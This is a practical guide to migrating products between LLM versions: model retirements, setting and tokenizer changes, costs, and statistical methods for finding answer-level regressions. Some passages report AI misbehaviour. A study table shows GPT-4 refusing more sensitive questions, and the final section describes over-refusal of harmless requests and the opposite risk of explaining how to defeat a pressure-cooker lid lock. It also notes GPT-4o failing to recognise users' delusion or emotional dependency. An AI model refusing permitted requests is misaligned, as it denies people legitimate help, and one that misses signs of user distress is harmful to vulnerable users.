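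OpenAI recommended GPT-5.4 nano as the new base for customers who had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano. But on 1 October, three weeks before GPT-4.1 nano's shutdown, it announced that GPT-5.4 nano would also be shut down by April 2027. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, offered to run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks longer than OpenAI.

During the same weeks, OpenAI was closing Evals, its platform for testing models. Existing tests became read-only on 31 October, and OpenAI scheduled the shutdown for 30 November, eleven days before the retirement of GPT-5. It directed customers to another tool, Promptfoo, so those who had built tests on Evals had to migrate both their tests and their products.

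### The removal and return of GPT-4o in ChatGPT

OpenAI's most public model retirement affected users of its chat app. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without advance notice. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 model. Operators using the API kept access to GPT-4o.

One stated aim was to spare people from choosing among confusingly named models. Willison explains that many users had stayed with GPT-4o because it was the default, and so had missed a year of improvements. But some of them preferred GPT-4o. One Reddit user wrote that GPT-5 might be stronger at coding and complex reasoning, but that they relied on GPT-4o for creative work and emotional nuance, where GPT-5 felt different enough to disrupt what they did.

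Altman gave way the next day and promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, it was back for all paying users, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. He also said OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave most users 15 days' notice. It said business customers could keep the model in their custom assistants until 3 April. It also said that it had used feedback to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

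That percentage may understate how much people valued the model. OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, so if the figure covers everyone on ChatGPT, a higher share of those who could choose the model did so. Willison cited 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 700,000 people.

The protest delayed the retirement by about six months and led to some changes in the new models, but did not prevent it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release. In *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT*, a user asked the company to stop turning "upgrade" into "replacement".

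Developers using `chatgpt-4o-latest`, a version of GPT-4o in the API, went through a similar sequence. They had about three months to move to another model, and VentureBeat reported that many teams were already evaluating GPT-5.1 as a "drop-in replacement". OpenAI recommended the chat version of GPT-5.1, then shut that down too, on 23 July 2026. Developers who switched to it on the last possible day had to migrate again within just over five months.

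### The vendors' case for moving customers on

Vendors can argue that most customers want the new models anyway. Fradkin observed developers on OpenRouter switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its successor within weeks, even though the old model was still available.

New models have also improved a great deal. Demirer and colleagues found that the median new model's score on a combined index of eight tests rose from about 0.1 when GPT-3.5 came out to more than 0.4 by the end of 2025. Because the price of a given level of ability has fallen, an operator that stays on an old model may be paying far more than necessary.

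Safety can also be a reason to retire a model. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Some of the people most attached to the model may have been among those it served badly, so keeping it available could have harmed them. However, Anthropic lists safety risks among the downsides of withdrawing models, along with the loss to researchers who need old models for comparison.

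Supporting every version would also take chips and staff away from newer models. OpenAI says that retiring models lets it focus on the ones most people use. If Anthropic is right that costs rise with each model it serves, keeping old models available would mean higher prices or slower progress for customers on current ones.

This case is weaker for operators with simple tasks. Demirer and colleagues found that people often used much less capable models for translation and trivia than for programming, and concluded that for many purposes the best models' extra ability did not seem worth the price. A shop whose assistant already handles refunds well may gain almost nothing from a more capable model, but would still have to pay for the migration.

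The vendors' arguments are also about whether to retire old models, not how to describe the work of replacing them. In one statement, Sanders told developers both that he thought o4-mini was much better and that some of their prompts would do worse on it. Vendors could include both points in a launch announcement.

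## Checking that existing code and budgets survive the change

The easiest first check is to change the model's name in a test copy of the product, leave everything else alone and replay saved conversations. Some failures are obvious because the vendor's server rejects the request, usually with error code 400, and the error message identifies the setting at fault. In other cases the request succeeds, but the reply has a different form, takes longer or costs more, and the operator may not find out until a customer complains or the invoice arrives.

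### Thinking by default in Claude Opus 5

Moving from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 can cause both kinds of failure, mainly because Opus 5 thinks by default. Anthropic counts thinking text towards `max_tokens`, the operator's limit on the length of a reply, and bills for it even when the text is not returned.

Suppose the shop ran its refund assistant on Opus 4.8 with a limit of 400 tokens per reply, which is ample for a short apology. If Opus 5 uses 350 of those tokens for thinking, the apology stops mid-sentence, and if it uses all 400, the customer gets no reply. Anthropic warns of the same problem in Fable 5.2. A prompt line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept Fable 5.1 from thinking, but it does not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above.

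Raising the limit restores the missing text but doesn't prevent the higher cost. A complaint might take three requests, with 12,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens in total. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, Opus 4.8 would cost 7 cents per complaint. If Opus 5 adds 500 tokens of thinking to each request, the cost rises by 3.75 cents to 10.75 cents, which exceeds the shop's 10-cent limit even though the price per token is the same.

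The format of the reply changes too. The API returns each reply as a list of blocks. When thinking is off, the first block is normally the text, so many programs just read the first block. With Opus 5, the first block can be a thinking block, which is empty by default. Depending on the programming language, the shop's code then crashes or sends the customer a blank message. Selecting blocks by type rather than position fixes this.

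Some loud failures appear only in certain conversations, so a quick test can miss them:

- Opus 5 rejects requests that turn thinking off and also ask for one of the two highest effort levels, a combination that Opus 4.8 accepts. If the shop turns thinking off everywhere but raises the effort for disputed refunds, every routine complaint will pass the test and every dispute will fail.
- When the shop's code returns the result of an order lookup, it must also send back the model's thinking blocks unchanged. If it edits or drops some of them, the first request succeeds and the second fails.

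The shop can restore the old behaviour by turning thinking off and keeping effort at "high" or below, but Anthropic warns that Opus 5 may then occasionally write a tool call as ordinary text. The shop's code would find no call to run, so the customer would get no refund. Anthropic suggests keeping thinking on at a lower effort level instead, where possible.

Turning thinking off is also only a short-term solution, because operators cannot do so on Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. The comparison of current models in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* shows that moving to Opus 5.5 also lowers the default effort level from high to medium and the price from $5 and $25 to $4 and $20. An operator that never set the effort level may welcome the smaller bill without realising that the model is also doing less work on each request.

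### An omitted setting in GPT-5.6

OpenAI calls its models' working text "reasoning" and lets operators set its level, from "none" to "max". Many requests leave the setting out. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 usually treated a missing setting as "none", but GPT-5.6 treats it as "medium". The same request therefore becomes slower and more expensive. Operators coming from GPT-5.5 are less likely to notice a difference, because that model also usually defaulted to "medium".

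The change can also stop a product from working, because GPT-5.6 accepts function tools in the older Chat Completions interface only when reasoning is set to "none". If the refund assistant used that interface with GPT-5.4 and never specified a reasoning level, changing the model's name would make its tool requests incompatible. A product that only suggests headlines would keep running on the same settings, but its response times and costs would change.

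The shop can keep the old behaviour by explicitly setting reasoning to "none", but the next upgrade would take more work. OpenAI does not offer "none" on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and both models require the newer Responses API for tool calls. If the shop has time, it may be better off moving to that API now.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 can reuse its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation unless the operator chooses otherwise, while earlier models used only reasoning from the current turn. This can improve answers when the task stays the same. But if a customer reports a cracked kettle and then asks about a missing teapot, the earlier reasoning may no longer be relevant, and the shop may prefer the old setting.

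### Settings that vendors have removed

Operators can no longer change three sampling settings on recent Claude models. Temperature controls how much replies vary, while `top_p` and `top_k` exclude unlikely candidates when the model chooses each token. Anthropic introduced the restriction with Opus 4.7 and extended it to its cheaper Sonnet models with Sonnet 5. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and `top_p` from GPT-6 requests that use reasoning.

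This failure produces an obvious error, and deleting the setting fixes it. But developers may not see the error until they run the code, because most of Anthropic's programming libraries still define the old fields. Only recent versions of the Python library raise an error before sending the request.

The operator also loses control of the temperature setting. The shop may have set it to zero so that the same complaint would always get the same reason code. Anthropic points out that zero never guaranteed identical outputs, so the shop loses less than it might think. The shop should still run some complaints several times on both models and count how often the reason code changes.

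If the shop followed Anthropic's recommendation to replace Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 5.5, it would have more settings to check. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists five that cause an error: sampling settings, fixed thinking budgets, the old switch for turning thinking off, forced tool use, and prefill. Prefill means writing the start of the model's reply for it, for example an opening bracket to make it produce structured data. For that purpose, Anthropic now offers structured outputs, which hold the reply to a format the operator specifies.

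The same guide describes a change that produces no error. Sonnet 5.5 returns longer notes between tool calls as thinking blocks, which are empty by default. If the shop's staff follow the assistant's progress on a screen, they will no longer see those notes.

### Discounts for repeated text

Every request to the refund assistant contains the same two pages of policy. With prompt caching, the vendor stores a processed form of this text and charges less to read it again. On Opus 5, the policy's 2,000 tokens cost 1 cent without caching, 1.25 cents to store for five minutes, and 0.1 cents to read from the cache. Caching therefore saves money only if later requests use the stored text.

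An upgrade can change which requests qualify for the discount. GPT-5.6 automatically ends the stored section near the latest message from the user or a tool, so the section can include text that differs between customers. The next customer's request may then not match it, even though the policy is identical. Later requests about the same complaint repeat the earlier ones in full and should still match, but the first request of each new complaint may lose the discount.

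OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to cache text on GPT-5.6, so a prompt that the system keeps storing and never reads back costs more than one without caching. The shop can set the cache boundary itself, at the end of the policy, but it should first compare how many tokens each model reads from the cache and writes to it, because automatic caching may work well enough.

Some changes help the operator. Anthropic halved the minimum length of a prompt it will cache, from 1,024 tokens on Opus 4.8 to 512 on Opus 5. An 800-token prompt can therefore qualify for the caching discount without a code change.

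### The same text can become more tokens

A tokenizer is the part of the system that divides text into tokens. Because vendors charge by the token, a new tokenizer can change the bill for text that has not changed. The effect on the input bill is simple to calculate:

new bill ÷ old bill = (new price ÷ old price) × (new token count ÷ old token count)

Suppose an operator sends 100 million input tokens a month to Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $3 per million, for a bill of $300. If a new tokenizer turns the same text into 1.35 times as many tokens and the price stays at $3, the bill rises to $405. Operators moving to Sonnet 5 had reason to expect a similar increase, because Anthropic launched the model in June 2026 at an introductory price of $2 and planned to charge $3 from September. On 10 August, Anthropic made the lower price permanent, so the bill in this example comes to $270, which is 10% less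 than the original $300, although the price per token fell by a third.

Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 5 produces about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 for the same text. In *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, Willison (2026) counted the tokens in several documents and found large differences between languages. The table applies his ratios to the $300 bill.

| Text | New token count ÷ old | Bill at the actual price of $2 | Bill at the planned price of $3 |
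|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.42 | $284 | $426 |
| Spanish | 1.33 | $266 | $399 |
| Python code | 1.27 | $254 | $381 |
| Simplified Chinese | 1.01 | $202 | $303 |

The three human-language samples are all versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so an operator's own text may give different results. Counting tokens is still worthwhile because the English ratio, which Willison also got for Opus 4.7, is higher than the range of roughly 1 to 1.35 that Anthropic gives for that model and later Opus models.

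Anthropic did not cut the price to offset the new tokenizer when it moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Its *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) says that the tokenizer and the model's tendency to think more at higher effort levels both affect token use. Opus 5 has the same tokenizer as Opus 4.7 and costs $5 per million input tokens, as Opus 4.6 did. An operator moving from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 could therefore pay up to $675 for input that used to cost $500, based on Anthropic's range for the increase in token count.

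Output costs need a separate calculation. Sonnet 5 costs $10 per million output tokens, against $15 for Sonnet 4.6, so even with 30% more tokens, the same replies cost about 13% less. But Sonnet 5, unlike Sonnet 4.6, thinks by default. If thinking adds more than about 15% to the output tokens, Sonnet 5 costs more.

Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as a "drop-in replacement" for Sonnet 4.6 and says the new tokenizer requires no code changes. It also warns that limits on reply length may now be too tight. For example, a reply of 420 tokens on Sonnet 4.6 would take about 546 on Sonnet 5, so a limit of 500 would cut it off.

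Token counts can change more for images than for text. In an example from Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 guide, a 2,000 by 1,500 pixel image uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as on Sonnet 4.6. Even at the lower price per token, the image costs about two-thirds more. GPT-5.6 can also use more tokens for large images, because it keeps their original dimensions by default. If customers send the shop photographs of broken goods, the shop could shrink them before sending them to the model, provided the damage is still visible.

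### Average use and heavy use

Token use can also change when the settings stay the same. Xu and Wu compared GPT models with reasoning set to "medium" throughout, and recorded token use for 135,000 replies. The table shows total tokens per request on GPT-5.5 and then on GPT-5.6 Sol. Five per cent of requests used more than the figure in the last column.

| Test | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
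|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | 824 → 702 (−15%) | 1,087 → 954 (−12%) | 2,767 → 2,244 (−19%) |
| Olympiad mathematics | 3,684 → 3,527 (−4%) | 4,150 → 4,211 (+1%) | 8,751 → 9,128 (+4%) |
| Instruction following | 992 → 1,118 (+13%) | 1,357 → 1,847 (+36%) | 3,339 → 5,613 (+68%) |

OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as especially token-efficient, which matches the knowledge test but not the instruction-following test, where accuracy also fell. An operator whose work resembled the latter would underestimate the increase by looking only at the median. The mean determines the total bill, and the 95th percentile shows how many requests may exceed a limit such as the shop's 10 cents.

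In the same tests, mean token use on the mathematics problems fell by almost half between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, from 8,098 to 4,150. Xu and Wu asked single questions without tools, so their figures cannot be used to predict the cost of a refund conversation, but they show that one upgrade can reduce token use on some tasks and increase it on others.

In a post of 29 July 2026 about GPT-5.6 Sol's usage quotas, cited by Xu and Wu, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that the team had focused on average and median usage before launch and missed cases in the long tail where usage was substantially higher. An operator can make the same mistake if a few customers account for much of its traffic, so it should check those customers separately.

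A higher price per token does not always mean a higher bill. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has a higher token price than earlier models but had a lower estimated cost per task in several evaluations, because it used far fewer output tokens. The shop can compare models by cost per successful task, a measure OpenAI recommends. If the old model handles 1,000 complaints at 7 cents each and gets 900 right, each correct result costs 7.8 cents. If the new model handles the same complaints at 10.75 cents each and gets 930 right, each correct result costs 11.6 cents. The shop would then have to decide whether 30 more correct results are worth an extra $37.50.

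### Checks in order

The shop should do these checks while the old model is still available.

1. Search for everything tied to the old model, including configuration files, time limits, lists of permitted models and the price table behind any cost alert.
2. Record the settings that requests leave out and the values the old model gives them, especially for thinking or reasoning, caching and image detail.
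3. Change only the model's name in a test copy. Run whole conversations, including rare ones such as disputed refunds, and fix every rejected request.
4. Inspect the successful replies. Check that the code finds the text, that no reply stopped at the length limit and that nothing has vanished from the screens staff use.
5. Set the old values explicitly where the new model accepts them, then run the conversations again.
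6. Compare tokens, cache use, response time and cost on both models, using the mean and the 95th percentile as well as the median.
7. Adjust length limits, budgets and alerts to the new measurements before moving any customers.

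## Measuring which answers got better and which got worse

A new model can pass every check on settings and cost and still refund the wrong amount. The shop has to give the old and new models the same complaints and compare the results case by case, because an average score can hide answers that got worse. It also has to run some complaints several times, because a single wrong answer may be a regression or just chance.

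### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made one of the first large comparisons of this kind. They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions from eight tasks, at a low temperature to limit random variation. The table shows their results on three of the tasks.

| Task | Measure | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
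|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 numbers, prime or not | Correct | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| 50 programming problems | Passed as written | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| The same 50 problems | Passed after removal of text around the code | 52% → 70% | 46% → 48% |
| 100 sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |

The prompt for the prime-number questions asked the models to think step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, when its replies averaged 638 characters. In June they averaged four characters, too short to include any steps.

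For the programming task, the researchers sent each reply unedited to the automatic judge of LeetCode, a website of coding exercises. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, as if for display in a chat window, and the judge rejected them. Without the marks, its code solved 35 of the 50 problems, up from 26 in March. In a product that ran the replies directly, the number of problems solved would have fallen from 26 to 5.

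An average score can hide changes in individual answers. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on questions from the US medical licensing exam, its score fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. It had corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. On an opinion survey, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June. To measure chance variation, they ran each version twice. The March version gave different answers to 2.8% of questions and the June version to 7.0%, so chance could explain only a small part of the change. The shop can get the same kind of baseline by running its old model twice on the same complaints.

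### Lost ability and changed behaviour

The first version of the study tested only prime numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the data did not support that conclusion.

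When the same test was run on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Even when the models appeared to reason, they usually listed the possible factors without doing the divisions. The original test contained only primes, so a change in the default guess looked like a collapse in mathematical ability.

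The figures in the table come from a later version of the study, which added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's June score of 51.1% fits the objection, since a model that always answers "composite" would score 50%. The March score of 84.0% fits less well, because always answering "prime" would also score 50%. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than half the composites are even and so easy to recognise. The March version may have classified the easy numbers correctly and guessed on the hard ones.

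Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that the original programming test counted formatting marks as failures without checking whether the code was correct. The later result of 70% after removing the marks supports this objection. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) repeated that they had found no evidence of lost capability, and said that users now needed slightly different prompts to bring it out.

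An operator can lose just as much from changed behaviour as from lost ability. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that software built on a model might break when the model's behaviour changes. The distinction matters more when the operator chooses a fix. A new line in the prompt or a small change to the code may be enough if the model still has the ability, but otherwise the operator needs a different model.

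### Why ordinary regression tests do not work well

Programmers usually keep a set of tests for their software and treat any new failure as a fault to fix. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, gave three reasons why this approach does not carry over to language models. They used four prompts to have five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models label online comments and discussions as toxic or harmless, and treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible upgrade.

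The first reason is that individual answers change too often. Across the upgrades, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. Even upgrades that improved accuracy nearly always made at least one correct answer wrong, so a rule against any new failure would block almost every upgrade.

Overall accuracy has the opposite weakness of hiding too much. In one of the two data sets, only 41 of 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, higher than any model scored with any prompt. In the other, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, though only 42.5% of the discussions were toxic. Ma and colleagues recommend testing slices, which are groups of similar cases, and rejecting the upgrade if the score on any slice falls too far. The shop's slices might be lost parcels, complaints in Spanish, and orders in which only one of several items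 arrived broken.

The second reason is that the effect of an upgrade depends on the prompt. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on the comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples. The shop should record which prompt produced each result and keep old versions of its prompts.

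Random variation is the third reason, since a test can pass on one run and fail on the next. But Ma and colleagues found that it did not explain most regressions. When they ran inputs 20 times, 63.8% of the regressions were on inputs where the model gave the same answer every time.

### How often a single trial reveals a regression

Suppose the old model handles a certain complaint correctly in 90% of trials and the new one in 66%. The shop does not know these rates and runs the complaint once on each model. Four results are possible.

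| Old model | New model | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.90 × 0.66 = 59.4% |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.90 × 0.34 = 30.6% |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.10 × 0.66 = 6.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.10 × 0.34 = 3.4% |

Only the second result looks like a regression, so the shop would notice the problem 31% of the time. In 7% of cases, the complaint would even seem to have improved.

Testing each model once per complaint also produces false alarms. If both models handle a complaint correctly 90% of the time, the old model will be right and the new one wrong in 9% of comparisons (0.90 × 0.10). In a set of 1,000 such complaints, that makes about 90 apparent regressions even though the new model is just as accurate.

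### Three GPT upgrades with 50 trials per question

Xu and Wu asked each question 50 times, each time in a new conversation, which was often enough to separate real changes from chance. They studied the upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and directly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Their 900 questions came from three public tests: 500 from SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge), 100 from Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and 300 from IFBench (instruction following).

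To see how they decided whether accuracy on a question had changed, suppose the old model gets the complaint in the example above right in 45 of 50 trials and the new one in 33.

1. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good at the question. Here it is about 0.7%.
2. The next step allows for the number of questions. If the cut-off were 5% for each of 300 questions, up to about 15 unchanged ones would look changed by chance. Xu and Wu instead used a method that aims to keep false alarms below 5% of the questions it flags. It ranks the probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 5% × k/300. If the complaint ranked 50th, its limit would be 0.83%, so it would pass.
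3. The success rate must also have moved by at least 20 percentage points, so that trivial changes do not count. The complaint's rate fell by 24 points, so it counts as reliably worse.

They then checked the procedure with a permutation test. For each question, they pooled the 100 results from the two models, split them at random into two sets of 50 and reran all the steps. They did this 1,000 times. For each test and upgrade, the procedure flagged no questions in at least 95% of the shuffles, so chance can explain very few of the changes in the table.

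| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.5 | Specialist knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| 5.4 → 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| 5.4 → 5.5 | Instruction following | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Specialist knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
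| 5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| 5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Instruction following | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 → 5.6 Sol | Specialist knowledge | +3.8 points | 10.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| 5.4 → 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | +3.2 points | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.4 → 5.6 Sol | Instruction following | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

Every row contains both gains and losses. Instruction following rose 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, with answers reliably better on 34 of the 300 prompts and reliably worse on 25.

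The same row shows how hard it is to prove that nothing has changed. Xu and Wu could be fairly confident that any change was smaller than 20 points for 167 prompts, but 50 trials per model were too few to tell for the other 74. An operator that finds no significant regression on a prompt therefore cannot assume that the two models are equivalent on it.

Operators that skip a version cannot estimate the effect by adding up the results of the two smaller upgrades. In mathematics, results changed reliably on 23% of questions from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and on 24% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but on only 15% from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Some changes from the first upgrade must have been reversed in the second.

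Xu and Wu also tested what an operator would have learned from one trial by picking a random result for each question and model. Across all nine rows, answers to 202 questions had become reliably worse, but the single trials showed a correct answer turning into a wrong one for only 87 of these, fewer than half. They showed the same change for another 88 questions, most of which were inconclusive or practically unchanged in the full data. The full data therefore confirmed only about half of the regressions that appeared in the single trials.

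### Strict and loose scoring

Whether an answer counts as wrong can depend on how much the operator cares about format. IFBench scores each reply in two ways, using a method that *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced for an earlier test. In one of the paper's examples, the model must end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks used for bold make the reply fail a strict check.

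The loose check also tests altered versions of the reply, with the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these removed. The reply passes if any version follows the instruction. Zhou and colleagues warn that this can pass replies that should fail. For example, removing the first line may bring an overlong reply within its word limit.

Whether GPT-5.6 Sol does worse than GPT-5.5 on IFBench depends almost entirely on how strictly the replies are scored. Its average was 3.9 points lower under strict scoring but only 0.04 points lower under loose scoring. Out of 15,000 replies from each model, 771 from GPT-5.5 and 1,352 from GPT-5.6 Sol passed only the loose check. Similarly, GPT-4 did much worse or somewhat better in the 2023 programming test depending on whether the formatting marks counted.

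The refund assistant needs strict scoring for the refund amount and reason code, because the shop's code has to read them, but only loose scoring for the apology, because a customer will hardly notice an unexpected word in bold. The most relevant strict check is whether the shop's own code can read the output, since that is all the format needs to achieve.

### How far the published figures apply

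Xu and Wu wanted tests with questions that the models sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong. They tried 30 questions from each of eleven candidate tests and required that at least 35% of the 30 have a success rate between 10% and 90% for at least one model. Several popular tests did not meet this requirement, including MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, on which only 2 of the 30 questions qualified.

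This was a sensible way to look for changes, because a question that every model always gets right cannot reveal any. But the resulting figures are probably higher than the shop would see. The study also covers only one vendor's models and does not show how errors build up when a model acts in several steps.

IFBench uses only instructions that a program can check, so it would not include one such as "apologise without admitting fault". *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, acknowledges this limit and that some of the instructions may seem contrived.

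Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, had earlier found both gains and losses in smaller models that anyone can download. The study tested each model ten times on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The average score rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Most questions showed no reliable change, but Qwen got reliably worse on 12.7% of the questions and better on 15.3%. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law.

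Cacioli's exact shares are less certain than Xu and Wu's, for two reasons. Cacioli gives two conflicting totals for the Llama questions that changed, 426 and 591. The method also counts a question as changed if the two models' scores differ by at least two correct answers out of ten. If both models get a question right half the time, their scores will differ by that much about 50% of the time by chance alone.

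The evidence is stronger for Qwen, where the number of correct answers changed by at least nine out of ten on half of the changed questions. The number of losses was within the range that Cacioli obtained by shuffling the version labels, but the losses may still be real. The shuffling seems to have kept each question's ten answers together. If so, it tests whether losses outnumber gains and cannot show whether a particular loss is real.

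Cacioli also found that the new model tended to do worse on questions the old model usually got right, and better on those it usually got wrong. Part of this is a statistical effect called regression to the mean. If the shop tests the new model only on complaints that the old model got right in one run, some of those successes will have been luck. The new model will then seem worse than the old one even if they are equally good. Running the old model again on the same complaints shows how many of its successes were luck.

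### Planning a comparison for the shop

The shop first needs a set of complaints and a way to mark the answers. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests keeping 50 to 200 cases that are quick enough to run after every change, and at least 100 for a new product, including unusual and hostile inputs. The shop can check the refund amount and reason code automatically. Because the wording of the apologies will vary, staff can judge them against written criteria.

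Some requirements need a larger test set. For example, the shop may require that at least 98 in 100 complaints about late deliveries end correctly. If the new model handles 100 of these complaints without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be almost 3%. To be 95% confident that the model meets the requirement, the shop would need it to handle 149 different complaints without a failure.

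The number of trials needed depends on how small a drop in accuracy the shop wants to detect on a single complaint. The table assumes that the old model was right every time, and shows how far the new model's accuracy must fall before Fisher's test gives a probability below 5%.

| Trials per model | New model's correct answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Not possible, even with 0 | – |
| 5 | 1 or fewer | 20% |
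| 10 | 5 or fewer | 50% |
| 20 | 15 or fewer | 75% |
| 50 | 44 or fewer | 88% |

These limits apply to one complaint, and would be stricter with a correction for testing many. Cacioli estimates that three trials per question are enough to tell easy questions from hard ones with high reliability across a whole test, but three trials cannot establish that a particular complaint has got worse.

Running all 1,000 complaints 50 times on each model would cost $8,875, at the earlier example's rates of 7 cents per complaint on the old model and 10.75 cents on the new one. A cheaper plan is to run all 1,000 once on each model, for $177.50, and then run 100 of them 50 times, for $887.50 more. The 100 should include the complaints whose answers seemed to change in the first run. They should also include those where a mistake would do the most harm, even if their answers seemed unchanged, because a single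 trial misses many regressions. For the complaints chosen because they seemed to change, the shop should leave the first run out of the final count, since some will have been chosen only by chance.

One trial per complaint can still be enough to find a problem in a whole group. In the earlier example, 15 orders with one broken item among several went from right to wrong. Suppose no order of that kind went from wrong to right. If the new model were as good at these orders as the old one, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the probability of all 15 going the same way would be 1 in 16,384. The shop could be confident that the new model was worse at this kind of order without knowing its success rate on any single order.

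This calculation is valid only if the shop defines its groups before it sees the results. If it picks them afterward, it can always find one that happened to do badly, so it should confirm the pattern on new complaints. Results for very small groups are also unreliable. In the data from Xu and Wu, GPT-5.5 scored 27.5 points lower than GPT-5.4 on military science, but the test had only four questions on the subject.

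Software may eventually help with the grouping. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups test cases automatically, reruns a few from each group after a change, and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse. This ranking found affected groups sooner than a random order did, but the paper tested it only on AI systems that repair software.

Operators could run even fewer tests if they could predict which answers would get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tests this idea on several families of small open models. On MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence predicted regressions fairly well. Given one question that had regressed and one that had not, it identified the regression 82–85% of the time. When questions the old model had got wrong were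 included, the figure fell to 59–63%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Other signals did better on programming and difficult mathematics, but they depend on internal data that vendors of closed models do not normally provide.

The shop also shouldn't test less because the new model's average is close to the old one's. *MUSCLE* (2024), which proposes a way to train models with fewer regressions, found more regressions in upgrades that improved overall performance only a little.

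## Checking what the new model refuses

A model can also fail the shop by refusing to help. Someone who asks which knife cuts through bone probably wants to joint a chicken, and a refusal loses the sale. It would be worse for the assistant to explain to a customer how to defeat the lid lock on a pressure cooker. An upgrade can make either mistake more common. The shop's 1,000 old complaints would be a poor test for these mistakes, because few of them are close to the line between what the assistant should answer and what it should refuse.

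### Where refusals come from

Vendors train models to decline some requests. They may also add classifiers, which can block a request before the model answers or cut the answer off partway. Their usage rules determine what customers may do with the model and who qualifies for an exception.

| Source of the refusal | What the operator sees | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Usually a written reply that declines | A clearer prompt or a different model |
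| A classifier | An empty or unfinished reply, marked as a refusal | Sending the request to another model |
| The vendor's usage rules | Either of the above, or no access to a feature | Applying for an exemption |

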